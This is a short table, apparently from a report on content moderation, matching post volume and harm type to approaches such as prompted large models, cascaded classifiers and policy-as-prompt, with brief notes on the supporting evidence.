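| Volume | Low | A large prompted model on every post | Cost, not accuracy |
| Volume | High | A small classifier first, then a larger model on what it flags | Practice at OpenAI and Anthropic |
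| Harm type | Visible features and clear exceptions | Policy-as-prompt | Gains from detailed rules on Bluesky posts |
| Harm type | Matters of degree or unwritten customs | Label-trained classifier | Lu and colleagues; Goyal and colleagues |
| Harm type | Rare or newly prohibited | Policy-as-prompt, or a classifier trained on generated examples | Mainly the lack of labels; few direct comparisons |
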